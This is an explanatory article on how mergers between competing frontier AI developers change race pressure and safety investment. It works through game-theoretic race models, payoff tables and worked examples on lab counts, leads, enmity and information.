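# Mergers and acquisitions between competing AI developers: their effect on race pressure, incentives and safety

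## What a merger changes in a race between AI developers

Competition to build the most capable AI systems can push developers to work faster and spend less on safety precautions than they would with no rival close behind. A merger between developers removes a competitor, so it may reduce that pressure. It may also increase it, for example when two weaker companies combine into one that can catch the leader.

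This section concerns frontier labs, the companies or projects that develop the most capable general AI systems of their time. In late 2026 the main ones are OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI, though Chinese developers such as Baidu also release models. Their ranking changes often. PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model* reports that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 passed Google's Gemini 4 Carbon on an independent index, and Amar Ujala's *एआई की रेस हुई तेज* (2026) counts twelve new models from Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta in the six weeks to 18 November. A Chinese news report, 新智元's *奥特曼曝出SI三大终局！最强AI只剩一家，否则熔掉全世界GPU* (2026), says OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman has named a union of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google as one way the race could end.

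Many people expect the race to lead to artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system that matches or exceeds people at most intellectual work. Race pressure is the gain a lab expects from moving faster or spending less on safety because rivals might reach AGI first. Consolidation is any change that leaves fewer independently controlled frontier labs. The question is when consolidation lowers race pressure.

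### The parts of a race model

A model of a race between AI developers needs competing labs, a choice between speed and safety, a prize for arriving early and a disaster that harms everyone. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models the choice as how each lab divides its computing power among serving customers, training stronger models and doing safety research. The prize is commercial leadership. The disaster is a catastrophic failure or a loss of control over AI at any lab, which destroys what every lab hoped to earn.

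The contest is the part of the model that decides who wins the prize, given how fast each lab moves. At one extreme, speed has no effect on the odds, and at the other, the first lab to arrive always wins. Gan picks a value in between, at which a one-year head start multiplies a lab's odds against a rival by 2.5. With three labs, one that is a year ahead of the other two wins 55% of the time, compared with a third of the time if all three are level. Gan chose this value to make the three labs in the model race at a speed assumed beforehand, and did not derive it from market data.

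A high enough risk of a shared disaster can slow a race without any merger. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that choose how quickly to advance while a safety threshold rises at a fixed rate. Once the more capable firm passes the threshold, both firms risk a shared disaster, which becomes more likely the further that firm gets ahead of the threshold. The firms race forever if this risk is low, but not if it is high. A slowdown is harder to sustain when firms can hide their capabilities for a while before deploying them.

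It is less certain that arriving first is worth so much. In *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019), Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, all then at OpenAI, point out that latecomers can use the front-runner's research and enter a market whose rules are clearer. The race may also have no end point, only a continuing effort to stay ahead. They present their analysis as a study of pessimistic scenarios in which being first brings at least a moderate advantage. However, AI Impacts' *Horizontal and Vertical Integration* notes that developers who think they are in a race might speed up even if the incentives do not make it one.

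### Why each lab cuts safety

A small example with made-up numbers shows the problem. Two equal labs compete for a prize worth 100. If both are careful, each has an even chance of winning, and a disaster wipes out the prize with probability 10%. Each lab then expects 0.9 × 50 = 45. If one lab rushes, it wins 80% of the time, but the chance of disaster rises to 30%. The rusher expects 0.7 × 80 = 56 and the careful lab 0.7 × 20 = 14. If both rush, their chances are even again, the chance of disaster is 50%, and each expects 25. Lab A's payoff comes first in each cell:

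| | Lab B is careful | Lab B rushes |
|---|---|---|
| **Lab A is careful** | 45, 45 | 14, 56 |
| **Lab A rushes** | 56, 14 | 25, 25 |

Each lab gains 11 by rushing, whatever the other does. Both therefore rush and expect 25, although each would expect 45 if neither rushed. Askell and colleagues call this a collective action problem. They list five things that make cooperation more likely: more trust, a larger gain when both labs are careful, a smaller loss for a lab that is careful alone, a smaller gain for a lab that rushes alone, and a worse outcome when both rush. In this table the payoffs have to change, because Lab A would rush even if it trusted Lab B completely to be careful. If rushing raised a lab's chance of winning only to 60%, a lab that rushed alone would expect 42 and its careful rival 28, and both labs would do better to be careful.

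If both labs have a single owner, that owner collects the prize whichever project finishes first, so it expects 90 if both projects are careful, 70 if one rushes and 50 if both do. It therefore chooses care out of self-interest alone. This holds only if no one else is in the race. If a third lab of similar strength stays outside the merger, the merged company faces the same choice as Lab A in the table.

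*AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) analyses a more detailed model. Two firms each decide whether to release an AI product now or test it first, and the paper compares their decisions with those that would maximise their joint profit, as a single owner would. Suppose testing catches every fault, the two products are either both safe or both unsafe, and the chance that they are unsafe is 55%. A safe release earns a firm 1 and an unsafe one costs it 1. Early release then loses 0.10 on average (0.45 − 0.55), so a single owner would test first.

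A firm that releases first, though, keeps a larger share of the later market. If that share is 80% instead of 50%, the head start is worth 0.45 × 0.3 = 0.135. This exceeds the loss, so each firm releases early whatever the other does. If the share is 70%, the head start is worth 0.45 × 0.2 = 0.09. Both firms waiting is then a stable outcome, but so is both releasing early, because a firm that expects its rival to release early does better to do the same.

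Drug companies also gain from reaching the market early, yet they do not generally race to the bottom on safety. Askell and colleagues think the most likely reason is that regulation, liability and customers make safety failures expensive for established industries. They expect these forces to be weaker in AI, where buyers can hardly judge how safe a system is and much of the harm falls on people who never bought it. Regulation has since increased, but the second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) found that most risk management was still voluntary. A merger removes the extra pressure from a rival but does not strengthen these other forces, so the merged lab's spending on safety then depends on the law, its customers and its own convictions.

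### What counts as absorption

Absorption means one lab takes over a rival's staff, computing power or models. It can happen in several ways, which differ in how much of the rival survives.

| Form | What moves | What stays independent |
|---|---|---|
| Merger | Staff, computing power, models and control, all into one company | Only what the merger terms protect |
| Purchase | The same, to the buyer | Sometimes the bought lab's management or research programme, for as long as the buyer allows |
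| Hiring deal | The start-up's leaders, often other researchers, and a licence to its technology | The start-up as a company, with its owners and remaining staff |
| Voluntary assistance | Whatever the helping lab offers, such as researchers or computing power | Ownership and control of the helper, which can stop helping |
| Government-ordered consolidation | Whatever the order covers, possibly everything | Possibly private ownership, with the state deciding who is in charge |

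OpenAI's 2018 Charter contains the best-known promise to assist a competitor. If a safety-conscious project that shares its values comes close to AGI first, OpenAI says, "we commit to stop competing with and start assisting this project". Such a promise could end a rivalry without a change of ownership, but only while the helper keeps it. A purchase is harder to undo, although researchers can still leave. Choi and colleagues note that former OpenAI employees who were unhappy with its handling of safety founded Anthropic. A merger that drives out its most cautious people could likewise produce a new competitor.

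Many large AI deals don't reduce the number of frontier labs. *AI in 2026* (Shivam, 2026) describes two such deals: Nvidia's agreement to buy Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models, and Apple's decision to base its own models on Google's Gemini. The joint safety work described in *OpenAI, Anthropic, and Google Join Forces for Safety as Antitrust Concerns Mount* (Yildirim, 2026) doesn't reduce the number either, since the three companies stay separate.

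AI Impacts distinguishes horizontal integration, in which competitors combine, from vertical integration, in which one company owns several stages of the supply chain. It argues that horizontal integration makes slowing down easier, while vertical integration makes it harder. Suppose one company makes the chips, another collects the data and a third trains the models, and none of them has a competitor. Any of the three could then hold up a development that alarmed it. If a single company owned every stage, slowing down would depend on that company being cautious.

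### Four ways a merger can act

Most arguments for consolidation start from the fact that a merger leaves fewer rivals. In Gan's model, a lab benefits from speed partly because it improves its chance of winning at the other labs' expense. If two projects have the same owner, that owner gains nothing when one improves its chance at the other's expense. Similarly, in a model by three economists that UChicago Harris (2026) summarises, each firm devotes a larger share of its resources to speed as more firms enter.

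But the effect of a merger depends on which labs merge as well as how many are left. Askell and colleagues expect a race to be worse when the front-runners are close together, and the race model of Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman gives the same result. If the second and third labs merge and catch up with the first, the race could become more dangerous even though fewer labs are in it. A lab with no competitors also has less need to please its customers, which Askell and colleagues think would probably weaken, though not eliminate, the market's reward for safety. Choi and colleagues find another exception when testing is unreliable. Competing firms may then each delay release and let the other discover whether the technology is safe, while a single owner would release both products at once.

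A merger also changes how much of the potential harm a lab takes into account. If a disaster would wipe out the stakes of three equal labs, each loses a third of the total and weighs only that third against the benefits of speed. Gan calls the part each lab ignores the hazard externality. If two of the labs merged, the combined lab would weigh two thirds, which is a reason to slow down. Even a monopoly would leave out harm to the public outside the industry. A lab that counts more of the harm slows down only if delay makes AI safer. In Gan's model, danger comes from training stronger systems and also builds up with every month a powerful system is in use. If safety research taught the labs nothing, extra months would only add exposure, and no lab in the model would slow down, however much of the harm it counted.

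It is harder to tell whether pooling chips, money and researchers raises or lowers the risk. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026), the paper behind the UChicago Harris summary, finds that splitting a fixed pool of resources among more firms shifts spending toward speed, so combining firms should shift some of it back toward safety. In the paper's model, more resources per firm always bring AGI sooner. Whether they also make it more dangerous depends on the number of firms. When there are few, extra resources can reduce the risk because firms can spend more on safety as well as capability.

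In Gan's model, by contrast, each lab has its own computing power, so removing a lab also removes its chips. That is closer to a bankruptcy than to a merger, in which the surviving lab gets the chips. Under Gan's assumptions, doubling the chips devoted to research makes capability advance about 1.4 times as fast at a given level of capability, while safety research does not speed up with the total number of chips. A merged lab that kept its old split between speed and safety would therefore reach dangerous capabilities sooner, with less time to learn how to control them. It would have to move a larger share of its chips away from capability research to offset this.

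Finally, labs can react to a deal before it happens. A lab that expects a rival to buy it or share the proceeds with it has less to lose by coming second, so it has less reason to take desperate risks. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) lends this some support, as it found a link between falling behind and unsafe choices in a short, simplified race. However, the link came from exploratory analysis, and each player's risk in the game affected only that player, so it is weak evidence about labs whose failures would hurt everyone.

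The expectation of a sale can also speed up the race. If buyers pay for capability, a lab that hopes to sell has a reason to show impressive results quickly, and investors have a reason to fund new labs to sell later. The prospect of deals could then add more competitors to the race than completed deals remove.

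## How removing a rival lengthens the leader's lead

How much a leading lab spends on safety may depend on how far behind the next lab is, and a merger can change that gap. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models this relationship, and much of the later work extends its model. The model is simple enough to solve by hand, and it shows which mergers lower the risk of a disaster and which raise it.

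### The model

In the model, several teams compete to build the first AI powerful enough to transform the world. Each team's capability, c, is a random number between 0 and a maximum, μ, with every value equally likely. Each team then chooses a safety level, s, between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works safely with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. The other teams' precautions don't affect the outcome, because only the winner builds anything.

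The maximum, μ, determines how much capability matters compared with cutting corners. A team can add at most 1 to its score by dropping every precaution. That will seldom change who wins if μ is 10, but if μ is 0.1, the team that takes the most risk wins.

Each team values its own safe win at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's safe win at 1 − e, where e is its enmity towards the rival. At e = 0 the team doesn't mind who wins, and at e = 1 it considers a rival's safe win as bad as a disaster. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) uses the same model to study a promise to give away part of the winnings. It explains e = 0.4 as meaning that a rival's win is 40% as bad as a disaster. A lab can have high enmity in this sense towards a rival it admires, if it would lose a fortune by coming second. A lab that thinks a disaster would be far worse than losing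 has low enmity.

### Why the leader's safety depends on its lead

Suppose all teams know each other's capabilities. The leader's capability is 1.8, the follower's is 1.6, and e is 1. Both start at full safety, so their scores are 0.8 and 0.6. The follower can overtake by lowering its safety to just under 0.8, which would give it almost an 80% chance of a safe win, whereas it gains nothing if the leader wins. The leader responds by lowering its own safety, and both keep making cuts until the leader's safety reaches 0.2. To match the leader's score, the follower would then have to abandon all precautions, which would make a disaster certain.

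The same reasoning works for any lead. Call the lead Δ and the leader's safety s. To draw level, the follower has to reduce its own safety to s − Δ, which is also its chance of success if it wins. If it lets the leader win, it expects (1 − e)s. Overtaking is therefore worthwhile if s − Δ is greater than (1 − e)s, which simplifies to s > Δ/e. The leader wants to be as safe as it can while still winning, so it chooses:

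s = min(1, Δ/e)

In Armstrong and colleagues' model, the risk of disaster is 1 − Δ/e when the leader's lead, Δ, is smaller than the enmity between teams, e, and zero otherwise. The follower never wins, but the leader takes risks to keep it from winning. Teams further back have no effect, since the leader only has to stay ahead of the nearest one.

The paper gives every team the same enmity, e, but the derivation also shows that if enmity differed between teams, the leader's safety would depend on the follower's enmity, or how much the follower minded losing, rather than the leader's.

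### Fewer teams on average

Before the capabilities are drawn, nobody knows how long the lead will be. With n teams, the chance that the lead exceeds some value x is (1 − x/μ)ⁿ. This shrinks as n grows, because with more teams the top two tend to be closer together. Averaging the leader's safety over all possible leads gives the average risk when e is no larger than μ:

average risk = 1 − [μ/(e(n+1))] · [1 − (1 − e/μ)^(n+1)]

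The paper gives the same expression in expanded form. If e is larger than μ, the average risk simplifies to 1 − μ/(e(n+1)). With μ = 2 and e = 1, e is smaller than μ, so the full expression applies and gives about 67% for five teams, 53% for three and 42% for two.

Armstrong and colleagues conclude that encouraging groups to merge is the most helpful way to reduce the number of teams. But the formula compares races between different numbers of randomly drawn teams. Going from three teams to two in the formula is like deleting one team at random, which might be the leader. A real merger involves particular labs. If the leader of three teams always absorbed the second and kept its own capability, the average risk would fall from 53% to 19%, far below the 42% for a random pair. If it absorbed the third team instead, the risk would stay at 53%. (These two results follow from the model's assumptions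 but are not in the paper.)

Lowering enmity or raising μ may reduce the risk more than changing the number of teams. Enmity (e) and μ appear in the formula only as a ratio, so halving e has the same effect as doubling μ. Either change lowers the risk with three teams from 53% to 32%, a larger improvement than removing a team at random. The authors think μ depends mostly on the technology, although research could favour approaches in which taking risks brings little advantage. They consider enmity easier to influence.

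### Mergers among three labs

This example uses invented numbers, and its arithmetic is not from the paper. Labs A, B and C have capabilities of 1.8, 1.6 and 1.1. Enmity is 1, and each lab knows the others' capabilities.

| Change | Highest capability | Next highest | Lead | Risk of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No merger | 1.8 | 1.6 | 0.2 | 80% |
| A absorbs B and stays at 1.8 | 1.8 | 1.1 | 0.7 | 30% |
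| A absorbs C and stays at 1.8 | 1.8 | 1.6 | 0.2 | 80% |
| B and C merge and stay at 1.6 | 1.8 | 1.6 | 0.2 | 80% |
| B and C merge and reach 1.75 | 1.8 | 1.75 | 0.05 | 95% |
| B and C merge and reach 2.5 | 2.5 | 1.8 | 0.7 | 30% |

When the leading lab, A, absorbs B, it removes the only rival close enough to make it hurry. C, which is further behind, becomes the nearest rival, so A can be much more careful without being overtaken. A merger between B and C also removes a lab, but if the merged lab is no more capable than B was, A is under the same pressure as before.

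If B and C do become more capable together, the risk rises until they draw level with A at 1.8, where neither lab takes any precautions and a disaster is certain. Above 1.8 the merged lab leads and the risk starts to fall, but the race is safer than it was without the merger only once the merged lab's capability passes 2.0. A modest gain in capability from merging the followers is therefore harmful.

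A merger might also change A's own capability. If the work of combining the two labs set A back to 1.5, its lead over C would be 0.4 and the risk 60%, still lower than the 80% without the merger. The merger would increase the risk only if A's capability fell below 1.3. If B's researchers and chips instead raised A to 2.1, its lead would be 1.0 and the risk zero.

That last result depends on the model's questionable assumption that all the danger comes from neglected precautions, so that a more capable AI is no more dangerous in itself. Gan's model does not include this assumption.

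### What the labs know about each other

Labs usually know more about their own progress than about their rivals'. If each team knows only its own capability, x, it chooses a safety level of x/(e(n−1)+1), up to a maximum of 1, so weaker teams take more risk. Armstrong and colleagues also consider teams that do not know even their own capability. They thought this was close to the state of AI research in 2013, when organisations knew what resources they had but not how hard AI would be to build or which approach would work. In this case, all teams choose the same safety level, μ/(en), again up to a maximum of 1.

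With μ = 2 and e = 1, the formulas give these risks:

| Number of teams | Teams know no capabilities | Teams know only their own | Teams know everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 3 | 33% | 50% | 53% |
| 5 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

More information generally makes this race more dangerous. This is an information hazard, a harm from spreading true information. The race is always safest when the teams know nothing, but whether it is safer for them to know only their own capability or everyone's depends on e and μ. With two teams and both e and μ at 0.5, for example, the risk is 78% if each team knows only its own capability and 67% if each knows both teams' capabilities.

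In the table, having fewer teams makes the race more dangerous only when μ is high and each team knows just its own capability. With e = 0.5 and μ = 2, two teams face a risk of 19% and five teams 44%. If μ is 5, the order reverses, with 3.0% for two teams and 1.3% for five. Only teams with low capability take risks in this case, and the best of five teams is unlikely to have low capability. A merger would then slightly increase the risk. According to the paper, this is not much of an argument for splitting teams up, since it applies only in specific situations and the new teams would have to forget what they knew about each other.

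Merger talks spread information too, because a buyer normally inspects what it is buying. If the deal goes through, the shared information does little harm because the two labs are no longer rivals. If the deal collapses, they are still racing and know more about each other. Judging by the model, this could leave them worse off than if they had never talked.

It is unclear how serious this concern is, because that depends on how reliably the team with the highest score wins. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) studies a version of the model with two states, in which luck also plays a part. A decisiveness parameter, m, controls how much a lead in score improves a state's odds of winning. A state whose score is 0.2 higher wins 73% of the time at m = 5 and 88% at m = 10. As m grows without limit, the state with the higher score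 always wins, as in the original model.

In one model of a race between states, greater decisiveness usually makes the race more dangerous, because a small cut in safety then improves the odds of winning by more. In a simulation with μ = 1.44 and e = 0.9, it was riskier for states to know each other's capabilities than to know only their own when decisiveness (m) was above about 6, and safer when it was below that. Learning that a rival is close leads both sides to reduce safety, but learning that it is far away lets both take more care, and the second effect is larger when luck matters more.

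Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate this with the missile race of the 1950s. Soviet leaders exaggerated the size of their arsenal, hoping the United States would give up. Instead, the United States believed it was behind and built missiles quickly. By 1961 it had 40 long-range missiles and the Soviet Union had 4. Two labs that exaggerated what they could achieve after merging might provoke a similar reaction. However, the paper uses only one historical case for each combination of a large or small gap and public or private information, so the cases illustrate the model more than they test it.

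### Friendly and hostile takeovers

Armstrong and colleagues list merging into joint projects as one way to reduce enmity, along with building trust, sharing technology and agreeing on common aims. But their model assumes the same level of enmity between all teams, while a merger removes it only between the labs that merge. After the merger, the leader's safety depends on the strongest remaining rival's enmity toward the merged lab.

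According to Emery-Xu and colleagues, enmity can be high because the competitors are already hostile or because the technology is so powerful that losing to anyone would do serious harm. They presume that the United States would have taken fewer risks in building the atomic bomb if its competitor had been Britain rather than Germany.

After a hostile takeover, the remaining labs may worry that they are next, and they may expect to be left with less if the lab that acquired its rival wins the race. A friendly merger could reduce enmity if outsiders trust the new management, or if the merged lab promises them access to the resulting technology.

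In the three-lab example, suppose that enmity starts at 0.25. A's lead of 0.2 then gives a risk of 20%. If A absorbs B on good terms, its lead of 0.7 is more than enough to bring the risk to zero. But if the takeover alarms C so much that enmity rises to 1, the risk is 30%, which is higher than before the merger even though A's lead is 3.5 times as long. In general, a takeover by the leader backfires if it increases enmity by a larger factor than it increases the lead.

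Reducing the number of labs would usually lengthen the lead by less than this, so a smaller rise in enmity could cancel the benefit. When μ is 2, three teams with an enmity of 0.5 face an average risk of 32%, while two teams with an enmity of 1 face 42%. The model offers no way to measure enmity in a real lab, so these numbers show how a hostile takeover could do harm, but not how often one would.

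### If there is no single prize

The model gives the whole prize to one winner, but some races may divide it. *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* (2020) describes a race model in which teams share a fixed market benefit in proportion to how fast they develop. A slightly slower team then gets only a slightly smaller share. The leader therefore has less reason to cut safety when a rival is close, and acquiring that rival does less to improve safety.

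Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, vary the size of the winner's advantage. In their model, two states choose between pausing development of superintelligence and racing towards it with a 15% risk of catastrophe. The smaller the winner's advantage, the less severe a catastrophe has to be for a mutual pause to be stable. As in the older model, the pressure to race is strongest when the two sides are nearly level.

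Their model also allows the leader to pause while the state behind races on in the hope of overtaking it. This cannot happen in Armstrong and colleagues' older model, where the leader always cuts its precautions just enough to win, so a reckless follower never causes a disaster itself. Once a follower has some chance of deploying first, a longer lead is not necessarily safer.

Stafford, Trager and Dafoe reach this conclusion in *Safety Not Guaranteed*, using a model where states can deploy a technology before they have learned how to make it safe. A weak or only moderately hostile follower does not use a risky technology unless it catches up. A highly hostile follower that is fairly close to the leader is willing to gamble, and the shared risk falls if it catches up. After A absorbs B in the three-lab example, C might decide that the race is lost, or it might take a desperate risk. The merger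 looks safer if C is far behind or does not greatly mind A winning.

There is little experimental evidence on which reaction is more likely. The main analysis in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* covered 338 participants, who chose between safe and unsafe development over several rounds. Being ahead made an unsafe choice less likely when both players had just chosen safely, but this was statistically significant in one version of the analysis (p = 0.048) and not in another (p = 0.113). A more robust finding was that participants tended to choose unsafe development after their opponent had done so. Absorbing a reckless lab might therefore make the others more careful even if it did not change the leader's lead, although the experiment involved only pairs of players and no mergers.

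Losing labs can also cause accidents. Emery-Xu and colleagues examine this by letting the loser's precautions account for up to half of overall safety. The risk rises as the loser's share grows, partly because each state gets less of the benefit of its own precautions and partly because the loser is often the weaker state, which took more risks to keep up. If this is right, A's purchase of C might be worthwhile even though it would not lengthen A's lead over B. It could stop C from causing an accident, provided that A made C's projects safer or shut them down.

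### If labs can catch up or enter later

In the original model, capabilities never change, and each team chooses its safety level once. Emery-Xu and colleagues also treat capability as fixed, reasoning that races between states are usually too short for a large increase in military budgets. That reasoning is weaker for companies, which may be able to raise money or buy more chips during the race. If C climbs from 1.1 to 1.5 after A absorbs B, the risk rises from 30% to 70%, and most of the benefit of the merger is gone. A lab that can adjust its speed as it goes, like the firms in Fudenberg and Koh's model, could respond to C's progress, but it would do so by becoming less careful.

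Both models also fix the number of competitors at the start. Emery-Xu and colleagues suggest that a better model would let states decide how much to spend and whether to take part, since most states have never tried to build nuclear weapons. A very long lead might similarly discourage new labs from entering the race.

But suppose researchers who object to A's takeover of B leave and start a new lab. If its capability is 1.4, A's lead shrinks to 0.4 and the risk rises from 30% to 60%. If the new lab reaches 1.6, B's old level, the risk returns to 80%. At 1.7, the risk is 90%, higher than if A had left B alone.

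## How the number of labs affects their speed and spending on safety

When labs are roughly equal in strength, unlike those in the previous section, the pressure to hurry depends more on how many there are and on what happens to an absorbed lab's chips and money. In Gan's model those resources disappear with the lab, whereas in the model by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues the remaining firms share them. Both papers conclude that a race between fewer labs is generally safer, but other reasonable assumptions weaken or reverse this result.

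### What a month of delay is worth

Gan models a takeoff period that begins when AI can automate machine learning engineering and ends when AI surpasses human scientists in every field. At full speed, a lab uses 50% of its computing power for capability research, 5% for safety research and 45% for serving customers, and the takeoff lasts 18 months. Each lab chooses its capability research share once, for the whole period. Its safety share stays at 5%, and the rest goes to serving customers. Halving the capability research share from 50% to 25% lengthens the takeoff by only about four months, because extra research compute has diminishing returns and the lab's total compute doubles every six months.

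The model adds up the monthly risk of catastrophe over the takeoff to get a cumulative hazard, H, and the probability of catastrophe is 1 − e^(−H). For example, a hazard of 1% a month for a year adds up to 0.12, which gives a probability of about 11%. The hazards from different labs add together.

An extra month before the end of the takeoff allows more safety research but also prolongs exposure to powerful systems. At full speed, the extra research lowers the cumulative hazard by about 10.8 percentage points and the extra exposure raises it by about 2.6. Gan calls the net reduction, about 8.3 points when calculated from unrounded figures, the value of a month. Under the baseline assumptions, this value rises with the labs' speed, from about 5.0 points when labs put 11% of their compute into research to 8.3 at 50% and 8.9 at 75%.

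### The hurdle a month of delay must clear

A lab slows down only if the value of a month exceeds what the delay costs it. For N equal labs, Gan shows that the value of a month has to reach this hurdle:

hurdle = Nr + κ(N − 1)π, where π = Π/(Π + NB)

Here r is the monthly discount rate and κ measures how much a head start improves a lab's odds of winning. Π is the commercial prize, and B is what each lab is worth if there is no catastrophe, whether or not it wins the prize. π is the prize's share of everything at stake. In the baseline there are three labs, r is 0.25% a month, κ is 0.075 and the prize is worth three times B, so π is one half.

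| Part of the hurdle | Formula | Three labs |
|---|---|---|
| Discounting | r | 0.25% |
| Hazard externality | (N − 1)r | 0.50% |
| Contest | κ(N − 1)π | 7.5% |
| Total | Nr + κ(N − 1)π | 8.3% |

Discounting reflects how much less profits are worth when they arrive later. If a common rule delays every lab equally, their odds of winning the race don't change, so this loss of value is the only downside of the delay that matters. The same is true for a single owner of the whole industry.

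Discounting alone means a month of delay has to be worth 0.25% before a lab will wait. With three labs, the hazard externality raises this to 0.75%, because a lab that waits alone bears the full loss from waiting but removes only a third of the hazard that an industry-wide delay would remove.

The contest term reflects the better odds that rivals gain when a lab waits. In the baseline, each month of waiting lowers the lab's expected payoff by 2.5%. That figure also has to be multiplied by three, because the lab's delay still removes only a third of the hazard.

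Suppose a month is worth 6%. If all three labs waited, the hazard would fall by 6 percentage points and each lab would lose 0.25% of its expected payoff. If only one waited, the hazard would fall by 2 points and that lab would lose 2.75%. Every lab would therefore prefer a joint delay, but none would delay alone.

### Two, three and four labs

Removing a lab lowers the hurdle for the others. Going from three labs to two cuts the contest term from 7.5% to 4.5% and the hazard externality from 0.50% to 0.25%. The prize makes up a larger share of what is at stake, but there is only one rival left to take it from. Gan reports these results:

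| Labs | Hurdle per month | Compute spent on capability research | Length of takeoff | Probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5.0% | 11% | 27.7 months | 53% |
| 3 | 8.3% | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| 4 | 10.6% | 95% | 14.6 months | 81% |

With four labs, the labs spend all their compute on research except the fixed 5% for safety. A fifth lab changes nothing, since the labs are already at this limit. A merger from five labs to four would therefore not slow the race, while a merger from three to two would lengthen it by almost ten months.

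These figures describe a scenario and are not estimates of the real risk. The 75% probability and the 18 months come from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development. Gan also chose κ so that three labs would spend 50% of their compute on research, so the three-lab row is an input and only the other two rows are results.

An error of a factor of two in κ would also change the risk about as much as adding or removing a lab. If a head start mattered half as much, three labs would spend 8% of their compute on research and face a 49% risk, slightly less than two labs face in the baseline. If it mattered twice as much, three labs would behave like four.

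Competition has less effect when the danger is lower. Gan repeats the calculation with a 25% chance of catastrophe at full speed, which is closer to some published forecasts, although median estimates in surveys of AI researchers are only 5% to 10%. The three-lab hurdle falls from 8.3% to 1.7%, and the difference in risk between racing and following a common rule falls from 69 percentage points to 21.

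### The missing lab's chips and value

Gan does not analyse a buyer that keeps the other lab's chips, but the model's equations imply that the extra chips would often make no difference. A lab's speed depends on how much compute it uses for research, while safety learning depends only on the share of its compute it gives to safety. A lab with twice the chips can therefore reach the same speed by giving half the share to research, and it faces the same incentives when choosing that speed. If three labs became two and the survivors divided all the chips equally, each would put about 7% of its compute into research instead of 11%. The takeoff would still last 27.7 months, with a 53% risk.

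This reassuring result depends on a weak assumption. The model counts only what labs earn at the end of the takeoff, so revenue from customers before then is worth nothing, and a lab gives up nothing when it leaves chips to customers or takes them away. Real labs need that revenue. A merged lab with plenty of chips could serve its customers and still have more compute left for research, so it might well go faster. Extra chips would also speed up labs already at the 95% limit, as labs are after a merger from five to four.

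The formula also removes the missing lab's value, B. If the two survivors divided the value of all three labs equally, π would stay at one half instead of rising to 0.6, and the hurdle would be 4.25% instead of 5.0%. A buyer that takes over a valuable business has more to lose in a catastrophe, so in this respect a merger makes it more careful than a rival's disappearance would.

### When each lab adds its own danger

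The two-, three- and four-lab results rest on a further assumption. Gan divides a fixed amount of hazard among the labs, so at a given speed the industry is equally dangerous with two labs or four. This isolates the effect of competition, but it means that closing a dangerous project does not remove any danger except by slowing the others down. A second version of the model gives each lab a fixed hazard of its own, equal to a third of the baseline total. The hurdle is then:

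hurdle = 3r + 3κ(1 − 1/N)π

The next table uses this formula. The hurdles are exact apart from rounding, but the research shares and risks for two, four and five labs are rough interpolations from other cases in the paper.

| Labs | Hurdle per month | Compute spent on capability research | Probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 7.5% | about 34% | about 55% |
| 3 | 8.3% | 50% | 75% |
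| 4 | 8.0% | about 43% | about 83% |
| 5 | 7.5% | about 34% | about 87% |

A merger from four labs to three now makes each remaining lab race harder. With fewer competitors, each lab's share of the prize is larger, so a month's head start can be worth more to it. The hazard externality no longer changes with the number of labs, since each lab's project is as dangerous as before. Total risk still falls, because three faster labs are less dangerous in total than four slightly slower ones. Gan finds that total risk rises with the number of labs in every calibrated case from one lab to five, but does not prove that this always holds.

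Risk falls because a project closes. If the buyer kept the fourth lab's project running at full speed, the danger from it would remain. Whether a merger closes projects or only changes who owns them could therefore matter as much as the number of companies left.

### Removing a lab compared with other ways to slow down

Gan's results for restraint and common rules show how much the removal of one lab achieves by comparison. All of these cases start from three labs and use the baseline version of the model:

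| Change | Compute spent on capability research | Probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 75% |
| One lab nearly stops its research | 35% at the other two | 57% |
| One lab disappears | 11% at the other two | 53% |
| Common rule, delay of at most 12 months | 7.7% | 47% |
| Common rule, no limit on the delay | 0.06% | 6% |

A lab that nearly stops reduces the risk almost as much as one that disappears, even though its rivals remain much faster. When a lab disappears from the baseline model, the survivors take on its share of the hazard, which cancels much of the benefit of their slowing down. In the version with a fixed hazard per lab, the two survivors spend about 34% on research and the risk is about 55%, nearly the same as when one of three labs restrains itself. In that version, buying a rival and shutting down its research lowers the risk about as much as persuading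 it to stop.

Either change leaves most of the danger in place. Removing one of the three labs reduces the danger about a third as much as an unlimited common rule would. A rule that could delay the takeoff by no more than a year would do only slightly better than the merger, so the large benefit of coordination in this model depends on labs being willing to wait several years. At 0.06% research, the takeoff lasts 69 months.

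The number of labs also affects how rivals react to small acts of restraint. When all labs are nearly level, rivals respond by slowing down if Π/B is greater than N(N − 2) and by speeding up if it is smaller. If the prize is worth three times B, a lab's restraint leads its rival to slow down when there are two labs and has no effect on rivals when there are three. With four labs, the rivals would speed up if they were not already at the limit. A merger that leaves two labs could therefore make restraint by one of them more effective.

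Publishing research could remove race pressure without a merger. If every lab published its capability findings immediately, all of them would advance together, so no lab could get ahead and each lab's research would bring forward the danger from every lab. Gan shows that the labs would then choose the same speed as under a common rule. In practice, labs would publish late or keep some findings private, which would restore part of the incentive to race. Foreign rivals, which Gan's model leaves out, could also use the published findings.

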